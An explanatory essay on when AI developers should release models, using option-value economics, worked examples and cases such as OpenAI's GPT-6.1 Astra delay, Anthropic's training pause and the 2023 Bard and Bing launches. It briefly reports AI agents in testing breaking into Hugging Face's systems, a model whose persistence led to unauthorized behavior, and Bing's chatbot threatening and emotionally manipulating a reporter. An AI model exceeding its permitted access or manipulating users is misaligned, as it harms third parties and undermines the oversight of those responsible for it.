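# When to release an AI system and when to wait: the costs of forced action and of delay

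## What makes a release decision forced

The developer of an AI system has to decide when to release it, which means letting people outside the company use it, whether they are a few chosen users, paying customers or everyone. Developers test a model first because a capable one may help a criminal break into computers, or may do things nobody asked for when it works as an agent (a system that carries out tasks with little supervision). Testing takes time, and rivals, investors, announced dates and statutes can all make it harder to wait. In the simplest case, the developer must decide by a set date whether to release a finished model before its tests are complete.

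OpenAI came close to this situation in September 2026, when it said on the eve of its annual developer conference that it would hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a new version of its most capable model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the version "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, the safety head explained, and OpenAI had to weigh that gain against unauthorized behavior. Beaumont described the decision as a delay, while AFP's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026) treated it as a cancellation and noted that it was unclear whether a new Astra would feature at the conference. Outsiders will find it hard to tell a delay from a cancellation until the developer names a condition for going ahead. In either case, the conference took place and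 did not force OpenAI to release the model, so a scheduled event is not enough to make a release decision forced.

### Who decides, and what they can undo

Company leadership usually makes the final decision on a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for models that could cause severe harm, an internal Safety Advisory Group can recommend deploying a model, evaluating it further, or strengthening its protections. Leadership approves or rejects these recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The staff closest to the test results can therefore object to a release but cannot stop it. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI began rewriting these rules in August 2026. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, still gives a role to both the advisory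 group and the board committee. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before it moves on to outside users.

The role of regulators is less settled. California and the European Union have rules on how developers assess and reduce the gravest risks, and OpenAI documents its procedures in its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants legislation to go further. Under his proposal, summarized in Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, regulators could block a commercial release, and even training or internal use, if they judged the risk unacceptable.

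A developer can widen access to an AI system in stages, so the decision to release is seldom a plain yes or no. The stages differ mainly in what the developer can later take back.

| Form | Who can use the model | What the developer can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Internal deployment (before or without release) | The developer's own staff and systems | Further use, at any time |
| Limited release of a hosted model | Selected outside users, through the developer's servers | Access, at any time |
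| General release of a hosted model | Paying customers or everyone, through the developer's servers | Access, at the cost of disrupting many users |
| Open weights (published model parameters) | Anyone with a copy and suitable computers | Nothing, once others have copied the weights |

A hosted model runs on machines that the developer controls, so the developer can switch it off. Deployment of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 stopped in this way in June 2026. A week into the pause, thezvi, in *AI #173*, put the odds that it would end by July 1 at slightly less than even. If the model's weights had been open, Anthropic could not have stopped others from running it. But switching a model off only prevents further use. It doesn't recover stolen data or erase what an attacker has learned about a flaw in someone's software.

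A company that postpones release but keeps using the model internally still carries part of the risk, because a model can cause harm before it is released. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were still being tested broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* describes this as one of several breaches during testing at different laboratories. OpenAI now monitors every internal deployment in which a model can use tools. A thief who copies the weights of a hosted model can also turn it into an open one without the developer's consent.

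### The cost of having to act

An action is forced when the actor would otherwise wait, but something has ruled waiting out or made it too damaging. The clearest case is *zugzwang* in chess, where a player has to move, can only make the position worse by moving, and would pass if the rules allowed it. The last condition matters most. Wolfgang Heidenfeld objected to calling Aron Nimzowitsch's 1923 win against Fritz Sämisch the "Immortal Zugzwang Game" because Sämisch would have lost even if he could have passed. Likewise, if more time would not have improved the outcome of a release, the deadline did no damage, however bad the outcome was.

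The damage has a simple measure:

cost of forced action = V(waiting allowed) − V(must act now)

Here V is the value of the best choice among those open to the actor. Suppose that a model has one chance in ten of a serious flaw. Releasing a sound model is worth 100, releasing a flawed one loses 500, and shelving the model for good is worth 0. Six more weeks of testing cost 20 and are certain to reveal any flaw, in which case the developer shelves the model. Then:

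- Release now: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = 40
- Test for six weeks, then decide: 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70
- Cost of forced action: 70 − 40 = 30

The figures are invented, and the 70 would be lower in practice because real tests miss some problems. The gain from deciding later with better information is called option value. Here it comes entirely from the chance to avoid the loss of 500.

If that loss rises to 1,000, releasing now is worth −10, so a developer who must choose today does better to shelve the model and take 0. Testing first is still worth 70, so the cost of forced action rises from 30 to 70. In this case, the deadline leads the developer to shelve a model that had a 90% chance of being sound, rather than to release a dangerous one.

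The example also distinguishes a forced move from an expensive delay. With the original figures, the developer should accept losing up to 50 to delay for six weeks, since testing averts an expected loss of 50. If an investor threatens a penalty of 15 for waiting, the value of waiting falls to 55. That is still better than the 40 from releasing, so the developer waits and is poorer for it. A penalty of 40 reduces the value of waiting to 30, and only then does the investor force the developer to release. A statute that prohibits waiting also forces a release, whatever the figures, just as the rules of chess force a player to move. If delay would leave users without something valuable, however, that loss is an ordinary reason to release and belongs in V from the start. Action is forced when pressure from a rival, an investor, a deadline or a statute changes a decision to wait into a decision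 to release.

Developers could probably avoid most of what they call unavoidable, but with serious drawbacks. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights against theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it behaves as people intend). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company leads by three months, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of that lead. Anthropic also accepted the drawbacks of delaying full internal deployment of one model and pausing the general release of new ones, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed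 limit' on AI improving*.

Anthropic paused the release of its next model eleven days after listing on the stock exchange, when one might expect investors to be least patient. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares rose roughly 7% at the opening. By the close they had gained 15.9%, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading cannot show that the delay cost the company nothing, and investors were also digesting a long essay on regulation and a weekend of unconfirmed rumors about an Anthropic breakthrough in code-breaking. Still, this case does not support the claim that shareholders make waiting impossible.

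Even when pressure doesn't prevent a wait, it can shorten it. Amodei recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to build its successor, and Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days. Reuters took the gap as a sign of investor pressure. Amodei defended the decision by saying that even a short wait keeps a new model from starting on the next generation immediately, and that the company may lengthen the period later.

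### When losing the option to wait helps

Someone deciding alone is never better off being forced to act now than being free to wait. Being free to wait adds an option without removing any, so the best available option cannot get worse.

The proof assumes that the decider picks the best item and that nobody else behaves differently because the extra item is there. The first assumption fails for a committee that would go on testing forever, which might do better with a deadline. The second often fails between rivals. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a party in bargaining can gain by visibly giving up some of its own options, because the other side then has to believe what it would otherwise dismiss.

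Two developers, A and B, each have a model that needs more testing. If both finish their tests, A gets 70 and B gets 60. If B releases early while A goes on testing, B gets 80 and A gets 30. If B releases early and A also releases the same day, B gets 40 and A gets 10. To deter B, A threatens to release as soon as B does. B has no reason to believe the threat, because once B has released, A does better by continuing to test (30) than by releasing (10). B therefore releases early, and A gets 30.

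Suppose B sees A sign contracts that oblige A to release on the same day as B. B now gets 60 if it finishes its tests and 40 otherwise, so it finishes them, and A gets 70. By the formula above, the cost to A of losing the option to wait is 30 − 70 = −40.

A promise can work the same way. Suppose A offers B a valuable safety tool if B completes its tests first. B foresees that A would gain by stalling when the time comes, so the bargain fails. If A deposits the tool with a third party who must hand it over on the agreed day, A can no longer stall and B can accept.

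Losing the option to wait helps A only if the loss is conditional on B releasing. An obligation to release today regardless of what B did would deter nobody. B must also learn of the contracts before it acts, and believe them. If B releases by mistake, A has to follow, and two poorly tested models reach the public where there might have been one. The reasoning does not apply to a developer that has merely convinced itself that it must release early to get ahead of a rival. A developer that makes a safety commitment applies Schelling's idea in the opposite direction, by giving up the option to release early.

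### Two errors, and who pays for them

A developer can err by releasing a harmful system or by withholding a safe and useful one. Waiting makes the first error less likely only if it produces information or better safeguards. If the system was already safe and useful, the developer makes the second error for as long as it waits.

Much of the harm from a release can fall on people who had no part in the decision. Similarly, in the Hugging Face breach, which came before any release, the company whose systems the agents entered had not chosen how OpenAI ran its tests. The developer is also harmed, through lawsuits, lost trust and the burden of extra precautions such as monitoring. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. When a developer withholds a good system, it loses revenue, and the people who would have used the system lose its benefits, mostly without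 knowing it. The victim of a break-in can complain, but a patient whose treatment came a year late can't trace the delay to a release decision. As a result, public argument probably focuses more on harmful releases than on harmful delays.

Waiting too long to release a system can also cause the kind of harm that comes from releasing one too early. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best defenses against careless or malicious ones. He sells such systems and so has an interest in this conclusion, but it is plausible, since a model that finds flaws in software is useful to the people who repair them. In GPT-6.1 Astra, a benefit and a risk came from the same trait, persistence, which helps an agent finish a long task but may also lead it to exceed the limits of its instructions.

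A developer and the public can rank the same delay differently, even when they agree on every probability, because the losses fall on different people. In the first example, if the developer would bear only 150 of the 500 that a flawed release destroys, releasing now is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 150 = 75 to the developer. Testing first is still worth 70, so the developer releases. The public has to count the whole loss, so releasing now is still worth only 40 to it, and testing first is better at 70. The gap widens if part of the 20 that the developer loses by delaying is business that goes to a competitor with an equally good product, because that shift leaves customers no worse off.

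Developers can also be biased toward waiting too long. A developer receives only part of the benefit its model creates, and a company that expects blame for every accident but little credit for benefits that few people notice may test for longer than its users would want. Which bias is stronger depends on the model, but early release seems the greater worry for the most capable systems, where the possible losses to outsiders are largest.

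Company law can try to narrow the gap between a company's interests and the public's. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure on the condition that, in safety and security decisions, directors consider only its mission of benefiting humanity and not the financial interests of stockholders. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company, regards this as the most important of twenty conditions. On paper, directors must therefore judge a release by what the public stands to gain or lose. However, the duty falls on the directors, while under the *Preparedness Framework* leadership accepts or rejects the safeguards and the board's committee oversees that choice.

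## Checking whether the deadline is real

Before releasing a system early to meet a date, a developer should ask what it would lose if the date slipped by a month. The developer should also consider who is answering, because a sales team with a quarterly target has a reason to call a date fixed when it isn't. Some dates look firm only because nobody has asked the person who set them for more time.

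| Source of pressure | Question to ask | Who could move the date |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's expected launch | How many customers would leave in a month, and how many would come back? | Only the rival, which may not have fixed a date |
| A date the company announced | Who outside the company has made plans around it? | The executives who chose it |
| Investors or a stock market listing | Would the company run out of money, or would its shares fall for a while? | Management, unless investors can outvote it or withhold cash it needs |
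| A contract | Does a late release bring a penalty, or are the payments due anyway? | The other party, perhaps for a price |
| A government demand | What can officials do once the date has passed, and under what power? | The officials themselves, or a court |

### Where the pressure comes from

A rival's launch is the hardest pressure to check, because the rival controls the date and can keep it secret. In September 2026, Anthropic was considering a new model to counter the momentum OpenAI had gained from GPT-6 Astra, according to three sources cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Anthropic's results for that quarter give a rough idea of what falling behind costs. Its revenue still grew by about 47%, but that was down from more than 140% in the second quarter, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to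 US$10 billion* reported. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributed the slowdown partly to a rough patch in the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. But no company can grow by 140% a quarter for long, and Astra came out only in the last month of the third quarter.

Companies can move the dates they set for themselves more easily than outsiders might expect. In December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to put off work on advertising and AI agents and improve ChatGPT instead, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). Advertising still arrived in ChatGPT in February 2026. By August it was on pace to bring in $1 billion a year, according to a Russian report on the company's results, *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). That is about $83 million a month, or 2.5% of what OpenAI earned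 in an average month of the third quarter. An announced date is harder to move once customers have scheduled their own launches around it, but the developer can ask them what a delay would cost.

A company largely chooses when to list on the stock market, even though a listing seems like a firmer deadline. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed to sell shares to the public, sets no date for the sale. It includes a standard clause that lets the company keep postponing when the registration takes effect. Anthropic had already considered waiting until after the November elections, and OpenAI put off its listing until 2027 while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

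Once a company has listed, investors can pressure it by selling shares or by voting. At Anthropic their votes count for little, because a single share held by the founders' company carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects the majority of the directors. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, advises investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target. This is a better test than checking whether the authority formally exists, and a company with plenty of cash can pass it more easily. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026.

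A company's statements to investors about its rivals are weak evidence of how the company will behave. It has to disclose in its prospectus anything that might hurt shareholders, so it will list falling behind as a risk whether or not management would accept that risk. In Anthropic's prospectus, thezvi read the claim that the company would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to speed up its AI research, and concluded that it would not slow down alone. Anthropic announced its training delay five weeks after filing.

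Large contracts don't necessarily make any particular release urgent. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity is in place. It has also promised Google, Amazon and Microsoft a combined $252 billion, which it owes "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic owes the same amount whether a model comes out in March or April. If it waits until April, it loses the extra revenue the new model would have earned in March, but its older models keep earning, and it can use the rented computers to serve them or run more tests.

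NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains that Anthropic's revenue depends largely on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed, so slow growth could strain its finances and make a default more likely. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reported that the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of its commitments by the end of 2030, or roughly $9 billion a month. Revenue was then running at $81 billion a year, or $6.75 billion a month, so Anthropic needs it to keep growing for years. Repeated late releases might slow that growth, but a single one would hardly affect it.

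A contract that promises a customer a particular model by a set date is a better reason to hurry. The penalty for lateness is part of the cost of delay, but the developer can try to negotiate it down, since the customer may prefer to wait for a model that works.

Governments can punish a refusal in ways that investors and rivals can't. After Anthropic opposed the use of AI for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, the US administration moved to restrict its government business. A court ruled largely in the company's favor in August 2026, but in September an appeals court upheld a separate decision to designate it a supply-chain risk, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*. The dispute was about how the government could use the models, not when Anthropic would release them, but it shows that officials may carry out a threat to punish a refusal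 and that a court may undo only part of the punishment. A developer facing a government deadline needs a lawyer to assess what legal power backs it and whether a judge could suspend the penalty in time. Deadlines set by statute are usually firmer, although legislatures sometimes move those too.

### Google and Microsoft in early 2023

Google and Microsoft both hurried in February 2023, and neither gained much by it. OpenAI had released ChatGPT the previous November, and Google had responded with a "code red" over the threat to its search engine (Goldman, 2025). Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on February 6, a day before Microsoft presented one for its search engine, Bing. An example answer in Google's promotional material credited the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Another telescope had taken that picture almost two decades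 earlier. The press reported the mistake on February 8, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value that day. Worry about Microsoft may have caused part of the fall, and the shares recovered within months.

Google had rushed the announcement of Bard rather than the product. The public could not try Bard until March 21, so Google could have spent several more days checking the example in the announcement without delaying anyone's access.

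Microsoft, by contrast, released its chatbot straight away, though at first only in a limited preview. In long conversations the chatbot produced insults and threats, and in one exchange it told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions. According to StatCounter, a web traffic firm, Bing handled about 3% of the world's searches before the launch and still less than 4% a year later. Most people already used a search engine out of habit, usually Google, and the chatbot persuaded few of them to switch.

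Judging by Bing's share, Google would have lost very little of the search market by waiting another month. Google's managers could not have known this at the time, and they also had to worry that people would ask ChatGPT instead of using any search engine, as many did. Even so, Google recovered from its late start. In November 2025 it released Gemini 3, which beat ChatGPT on some standard tests. The Gemini service had gained 200 million users in three months, according to *OpenAI CEO declares “code red” as Gemini gains 200 million users* (Edwards, 2025). Google could withstand being late because it had a very profitable search business to support it, which few developers have.

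OpenAI then reportedly declared a code red of its own in the memo of December 1, 2025, in which Altman postponed advertising and agents. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025), he wrote that it was a critical time for ChatGPT, and the company set out to make the product faster, more reliable and easier to personalize. On December 11, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scored slightly higher than Gemini 3 on a model capability index from the research group Epoch AI. Training a leading model takes longer than ten days, so the memo can at most have brought forward a release that was nearly ready.

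OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, described "code red" as a management technique. He explained in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had used it several times before to make staff drop less important work and concentrate on one goal. Gemini's growth was a real threat, but the memo set priorities inside the company, which faced no external deadline.

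### What Anthropic gave up by waiting

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had just finished training the first Claude, and Amodei decided to continue internal safety tests instead of releasing it. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, more than half a year after the model was ready. Perrigo judged in *Inside Anthropic* that the decision likely cost the company billions of dollars. Amodei told him that he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

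Amodei later said on a podcast, as NDTV reported, that he had feared releasing Claude would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He said that waiting was "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic probably gave up the lead among consumers because of it, but that "probably the world gained a few months". On Perrigo's dates, the gain can't have been much more than three months, because ChatGPT's release started the race anyway. Amodei also has some interest in describing the decision as a sacrifice, since that supports his company's reputation for caution. Singh writes in *Anthropic* that, before the stock market listing, the founders told investors they were prepared to make the same decision again.

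For several years the revenue figures fitted Amodei's account. In 2025 OpenAI still earned nearly three times as much as Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. Anthropic then overtook it, taking in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, nearly $11 billion more than OpenAI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public*. The true gap is probably smaller, because Anthropic counts all of its sales through cloud providers, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales. Estimates of OpenAI's annualized revenue in the autumn ranged from about $50 billion to the roughly $70 billion given by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, but even the higher figure is below Anthropic's $81 billion.

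Anthropic's recovery shows that a company that releases second can catch up, although releasing Claude earlier might have put it further ahead. Anthropic caught up largely by selling to businesses, a market where ChatGPT's popularity with the public had not decided the winner. It had also raised $580 million in April 2022, when it had around 40 employees, so it could pay its staff while it waited. A developer with three months of cash left could not have made the same decision. Companies that failed because they waited too long don't give interviews about it, so the known examples are skewed toward companies that survived.

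### How long a lead lasts

A rival's launch date matters more if being first brings a lasting advantage. Epoch AI measured how long leading models stay in front, using an index that combines results from more than 50 tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024, the first of 17 models to take the lead by June 2026. Those 17 models held first place for a median of about seven weeks, and the longest lead among them, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. According to an analysis by the ranking site LMArena, reported by AIgazine, the average stay at number one on public leaderboards is even shorter, about 35 days.

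These figures are for individual models, and a company can stay in the lead by releasing a better model of its own. OpenAI led for more than five months between June and November 2025 with three successive models (o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro), none of which led for much over two months. Globaia, which runs a dashboard based on Epoch's data, counts 12 times since GPT-4 that the record passed from one laboratory to another. Since GPT-4 lost the lead, laboratories have therefore held it for a little under three months at a time on average. The figure for companies is more relevant to a decision about delay, because a company isn't harmed when its own next model takes first place.

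Many of the leads are also very small. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so seven weeks of progress amount to about two points. GPT-5.2 passed Gemini 3 by about a third of a point, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Epoch treats any increase, however slight, as a change of leader, and acknowledges that several leads would last longer if it counted only clear differences.

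One could use these figures to argue for patience. If rivals change places every few weeks, a developer that misses one turn at the top will soon have another, and few customers will notice a gap of two points. Only the closest rivals could take advantage of a month's delay, because most of the field is further behind than that. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the leading closed ones by an average of four months in 2026, and Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023.

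The same figures can also be a reason to hurry. Suppose a model released today would take the lead, and a rival will overtake it in 49 days whatever the developer does. Thirty days of extra testing would leave it 19 days in front, a loss of about 60%. The same delay would have taken up less than 9% of GPT-4's time at the top. If a model earns most of its money while it leads, each week of waiting now uses up about seven times as large a share of that period as it did in 2023.

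Which argument is right depends on what customers do when the ranking changes. If they switch easily, a developer that is a month late loses about a month of extra sales and can then win the customers back. If they stay with the product they tried first, a developer that is late to a new market can lose customers for years, but a brief lead in an established market attracts few of them. Delay therefore loses the most customers when a product is new and most people have not yet chosen one. ChatGPT was released at such a time, while Bing's chatbot entered a market in which nearly everyone already had a search engine. The preprint *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) assumes that the first to release gets the larger share. A developer should check that assumption against its own customer records before acting on it.

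### Telling a self-imposed deadline from a real one

A deadline is probably self-imposed if the company's own executives can change it without asking anyone's permission. This is more likely if they have already moved similar dates, as OpenAI did with advertising and its stock market listing. It is also more likely if nobody can estimate the loss from a month's delay, or if the only estimate comes from people whose bonuses depend on the launch. A date is also suspect if managers set it before they know how long the tests will take, as critics alleged of OpenAI's GPT-4o launch in 2024. A self-imposed deadline can still keep a team from testing forever, but the company should not release a model before its tests are finished just to meet one.

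A deadline is real when someone outside the company can impose a loss that the company cannot reverse by releasing later, though even a real deadline may be worth missing. A penalty clause or a government order that the courts uphold may make a deadline real. A bank balance that will run out before the next sale may also do so, which is why a month's delay can be trivial for Anthropic in 2026 and fatal for a start-up.

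Waiting can also hurt a developer that has no deadline. In the summer of 2022, OpenAI had announced no date for ChatGPT, and no contract or statute obliged Anthropic to release Claude. Amodei has said that delaying Claude's release probably lost Anthropic the lead in the consumer market.

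## Calculating what waiting is worth

Judged purely as testing, the months Anthropic spent on the first Claude before releasing it were worthwhile only if the results could have changed the company's mind. Economists have studied choices like this since the 1970s, mostly for land and factories. A developer can adapt their results to compare what it would lose by waiting with what it might learn.

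### What economists mean by option value

The owner of a forest can clear it for farming now, or leave it standing and decide later. Clearing is irreversible, and the owner doesn't yet know how valuable the standing forest will be. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) showed that in cases like this the owner should be slower to clear than a comparison of average benefits suggests, because leaving the forest standing keeps both choices open until the owner knows more. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

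OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives figures for such a forest. If it turns out to contain something precious, such as rare genetic material, preserving it yields 320 and clearing it later yields 140. If it doesn't, preserving it yields 60 and clearing it later still yields 140. Suppose that both outcomes are equally likely. An owner who promises today to preserve the forest for good gets 190 on average, and one who promises today to clear it later gets 140. An owner who waits to find out gets the better result each time, which averages 230. The extra 40 is the value of learning:

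quasi-option value = E[max(preserve, clear)] − max(E[preserve], E[clear])

E stands for the average over the possible outcomes. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives a general proof that this value can't be negative, because an owner who learns nothing useful can still do whatever seemed best before. But the owner should clear the forest at once if the extra harvest is worth more than the chance to learn.

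Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, applied the same reasoning to business investment. He said investors should invest now only if waiting one period would cost more than the probability that the next period's news will reveal the investment to be a mistake, multiplied by the size of the mistake.

The chance of good news doesn't affect this comparison. Economists call this the "bad news principle", after work Bernanke published in 1983. Maoz (2004) explains why it holds in *More on Bernanke's "Bad News Principle"*. An investor who waits for good news still collects the profits that follow it, just like one who invested at the start. Those profits are the same either way, so the decision depends on what happens before any good news arrives.

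McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, calculated how much difference waiting can make. Their firm can pay a fixed cost F at any time for a project whose value changes unpredictably. The obvious policy is to invest as soon as the value exceeds F, but they found that the firm should hold out for a higher value, V*:

V* = F × ε / (ε − 1), where ½σ²ε(ε − 1) + αε = r

Here σ² measures how much the project's value fluctuates from year to year, α is its average growth rate, r is the interest rate, and ε is the solution greater than 1. If σ² = 0.02, α = 0 and r = 0.02, then ε = 2, and the firm should wait until the project is worth twice what it costs.

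The case for waiting is weaker when a project loses value over time, as AI models do. If the value falls 5% a year, the firm should invest once the project is worth 1.19 times its cost. At 50% a year, 1.02 times the cost is enough, though larger fluctuations would raise the figure again. Rivals also weaken the case for waiting. McDonald and Siegel showed in a 1982 working paper that the risk of a better product suddenly making an innovator's product worthless works like a higher interest rate. A 10% chance of this each year would reduce the original figure from 2 to 1.33. A developer therefore has little to gain from holding back a finished model in the hope of a better market. Testing is a better reason to wait, because it can produce useful information within weeks.

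### A rule for testing before release

A developer that is deciding whether to release a model now or test it first needs five numbers:

- G, the gain from releasing the model
- p, the chance that the model has a serious flaw
- L, the harm that the flaw does if the developer releases the model
- d, the chance that testing finds the flaw if there is one
- D, the cost of the delay

We assume the developer collects G even from a flawed model, so releasing one is worth G − L. L includes any revenue lost if a flaw forces the developer to withdraw the model. If the developer finds a flaw before release, it shelves the model and gets 0.

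Releasing now is worth G − pL. If the developer tests first, it finds a flaw and shelves the model with probability pd. Otherwise it releases the model, and with probability p(1 − d) the tests have missed a flaw. Testing first is therefore worth (1 − pd)G − p(1 − d)L − D. Subtracting the value of releasing now leaves pd(L − G) − D, so waiting is better when:

p × d × (L − G) > D

This is Bernanke's comparison applied to a release. The chance that the delay reveals a mistake is pd, and avoiding the mistake saves L but gives up G. With G = 100, p = 0.1, L = 600, d = 0.8 and D = 15:

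- Release now: 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 40
- Test first: 0.92 × 100 − 0.02 × 600 − 15 = 65
- Gain from waiting: 0.1 × 0.8 × 500 − 15 = 25

The 25 is also the cost of forced action if something prevents the developer from testing. In *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use "option value" for this kind of gain from being free to postpone. Arrow and Fisher's measure would be 40, because it is the value of the information to someone who has already decided not to act yet, before subtracting the cost of delay. Fisher argued that the two concepts were equivalent, but Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) distinguished the value of learning from the net value of holding back. Anyone who quotes an option value for a release should say whether they have already subtracted the cost of delay.

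A developer can't decide whether to test first from the average value of a release alone. A 10% chance of losing 600 and a 60% chance of losing 100 both give an expected harm of 60, so releasing now is worth 40 in both cases. But a loss of 100 only cancels the gain from release, so finding that flaw saves nothing and the developer loses 15 by delaying. A 1% chance of losing 6,000 also gives an expected harm of 60, but testing then saves about 47 on average, provided the tests are as likely to detect this rarer flaw when it is present.

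The bad news principle applies too. Suppose a sound model is worth 200 instead of 100, while a flawed one still loses 500 overall. Both choices are worth 90 more than before, so testing first is still better by 25. The larger payoff affects the decision only if it also increases the loss from delay, as it may well do. If that loss exceeds 40, the developer should release immediately.

Developers can often repair a flaw instead of abandoning the model. If the repair costs 30, finding the flaw saves 570 rather than 500, and the value of testing first rises from 65 to 70.6.

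A developer can apply the rule again after the model passes. The chance of a flaw has fallen from 10% to about 2.2%, because only 2 of the 92 cases in which the model passes involve a flaw. A second round that found 80% of the remaining flaws would save about 8.7 on average and cost another 15, so the developer should release. Repeating this calculation after each round would keep a committee from testing forever.

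### Changing one figure at a time

The choice between releasing and testing depends more on some of these numbers than on others. Each row after the first changes one thing in the original example.

| Case | Release now | Test first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 40 | 65 | Test first |
| Fast withdrawal cuts L to 200 | 80 | 73 | Release now |
| Tests also reject 10% of sound models | 40 | 56 | Test first |
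| A rival is certain to release during the delay and take 40 of G | 40 | 28.2 | Release now |
| The developer bears half the harm | 70 | 71 | Test first, barely |

Fast withdrawal reverses the decision because it removes most of the harm that testing would have prevented. An 8% chance of avoiding a loss of 100 doesn't justify a delay that loses 15. With the other figures unchanged, testing first is better only if L exceeds 287.5. A developer could therefore be right to offer a model through its own servers at once but test it before publishing the weights, which nobody can withdraw. The lower figure for L is realistic only if the developer notices the harm quickly and most of it stops once the model is withdrawn.

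False alarms make waiting less attractive. If the tests wrongly reject 10% of sound models, the developer misses a gain of 100 in 9% of cases, an average loss of 9. Testing first is still the better choice unless the tests reject more than about 28% of sound models. The loss is smaller if a false alarm leads to another week of checks, because the developer then loses a week's business rather than the whole model.

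A rival can take customers only if the developer eventually releases the model, which happens in 92% of cases. Losing 40 in those cases is an average loss of 36.8. If r is the chance that the rival releases first, waiting is worth 65 − 36.8r, which falls below 40 once r is more than about 68%. This treats r as fixed, but a rival may well change its plans when it sees what the developer does.

### The developer's answer and the public's

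When outsiders bear half the harm, the developer counts only 300 of the 600. Releasing now is then worth 70 to the developer and testing first is worth 71, so it would still test, but it gains only 1 from waiting. The public, which counts all the harm, gains 25.

A developer with a margin of 1 will give up testing for reasons that would hardly matter to one that bore all the harm. By its own figures, it should release without testing if the rival has more than about a 3% chance of going first, compared with 68% in the original case, or if the tests reject more than about 1% of sound models. If its share of the harm falls below about 48%, it has no reason to test, even with no rivals and no false alarms.

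*Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource* similarly finds that private decision-makers invest more in projects that damage the environment than is best for society. Making the developer pay for more of the harm would bring its answer closer to the public's.

### What has to be true for waiting to pay

The rule supports a delay only if waiting produces information that can change the decision, and if the harm is hard to undo. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* summarizes a similar list of conditions from Dixit and Pindyck: the investment is at least partly irreversible, its rewards are uncertain, and the investor can postpone it while learning more.

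Uncertainty alone is no reason to wait. The OECD chapter points out that delay gains nothing if further information can't resolve the decision-maker's ignorance. Bernanke added that uncertainty should affect the decision only if it will shrink soon. If a flaw appears only when millions of people use a model, internal tests can't find it, so d is 0. The developer then loses 15 by waiting and learns nothing about that flaw. Learning about it would require another method, such as a small release.

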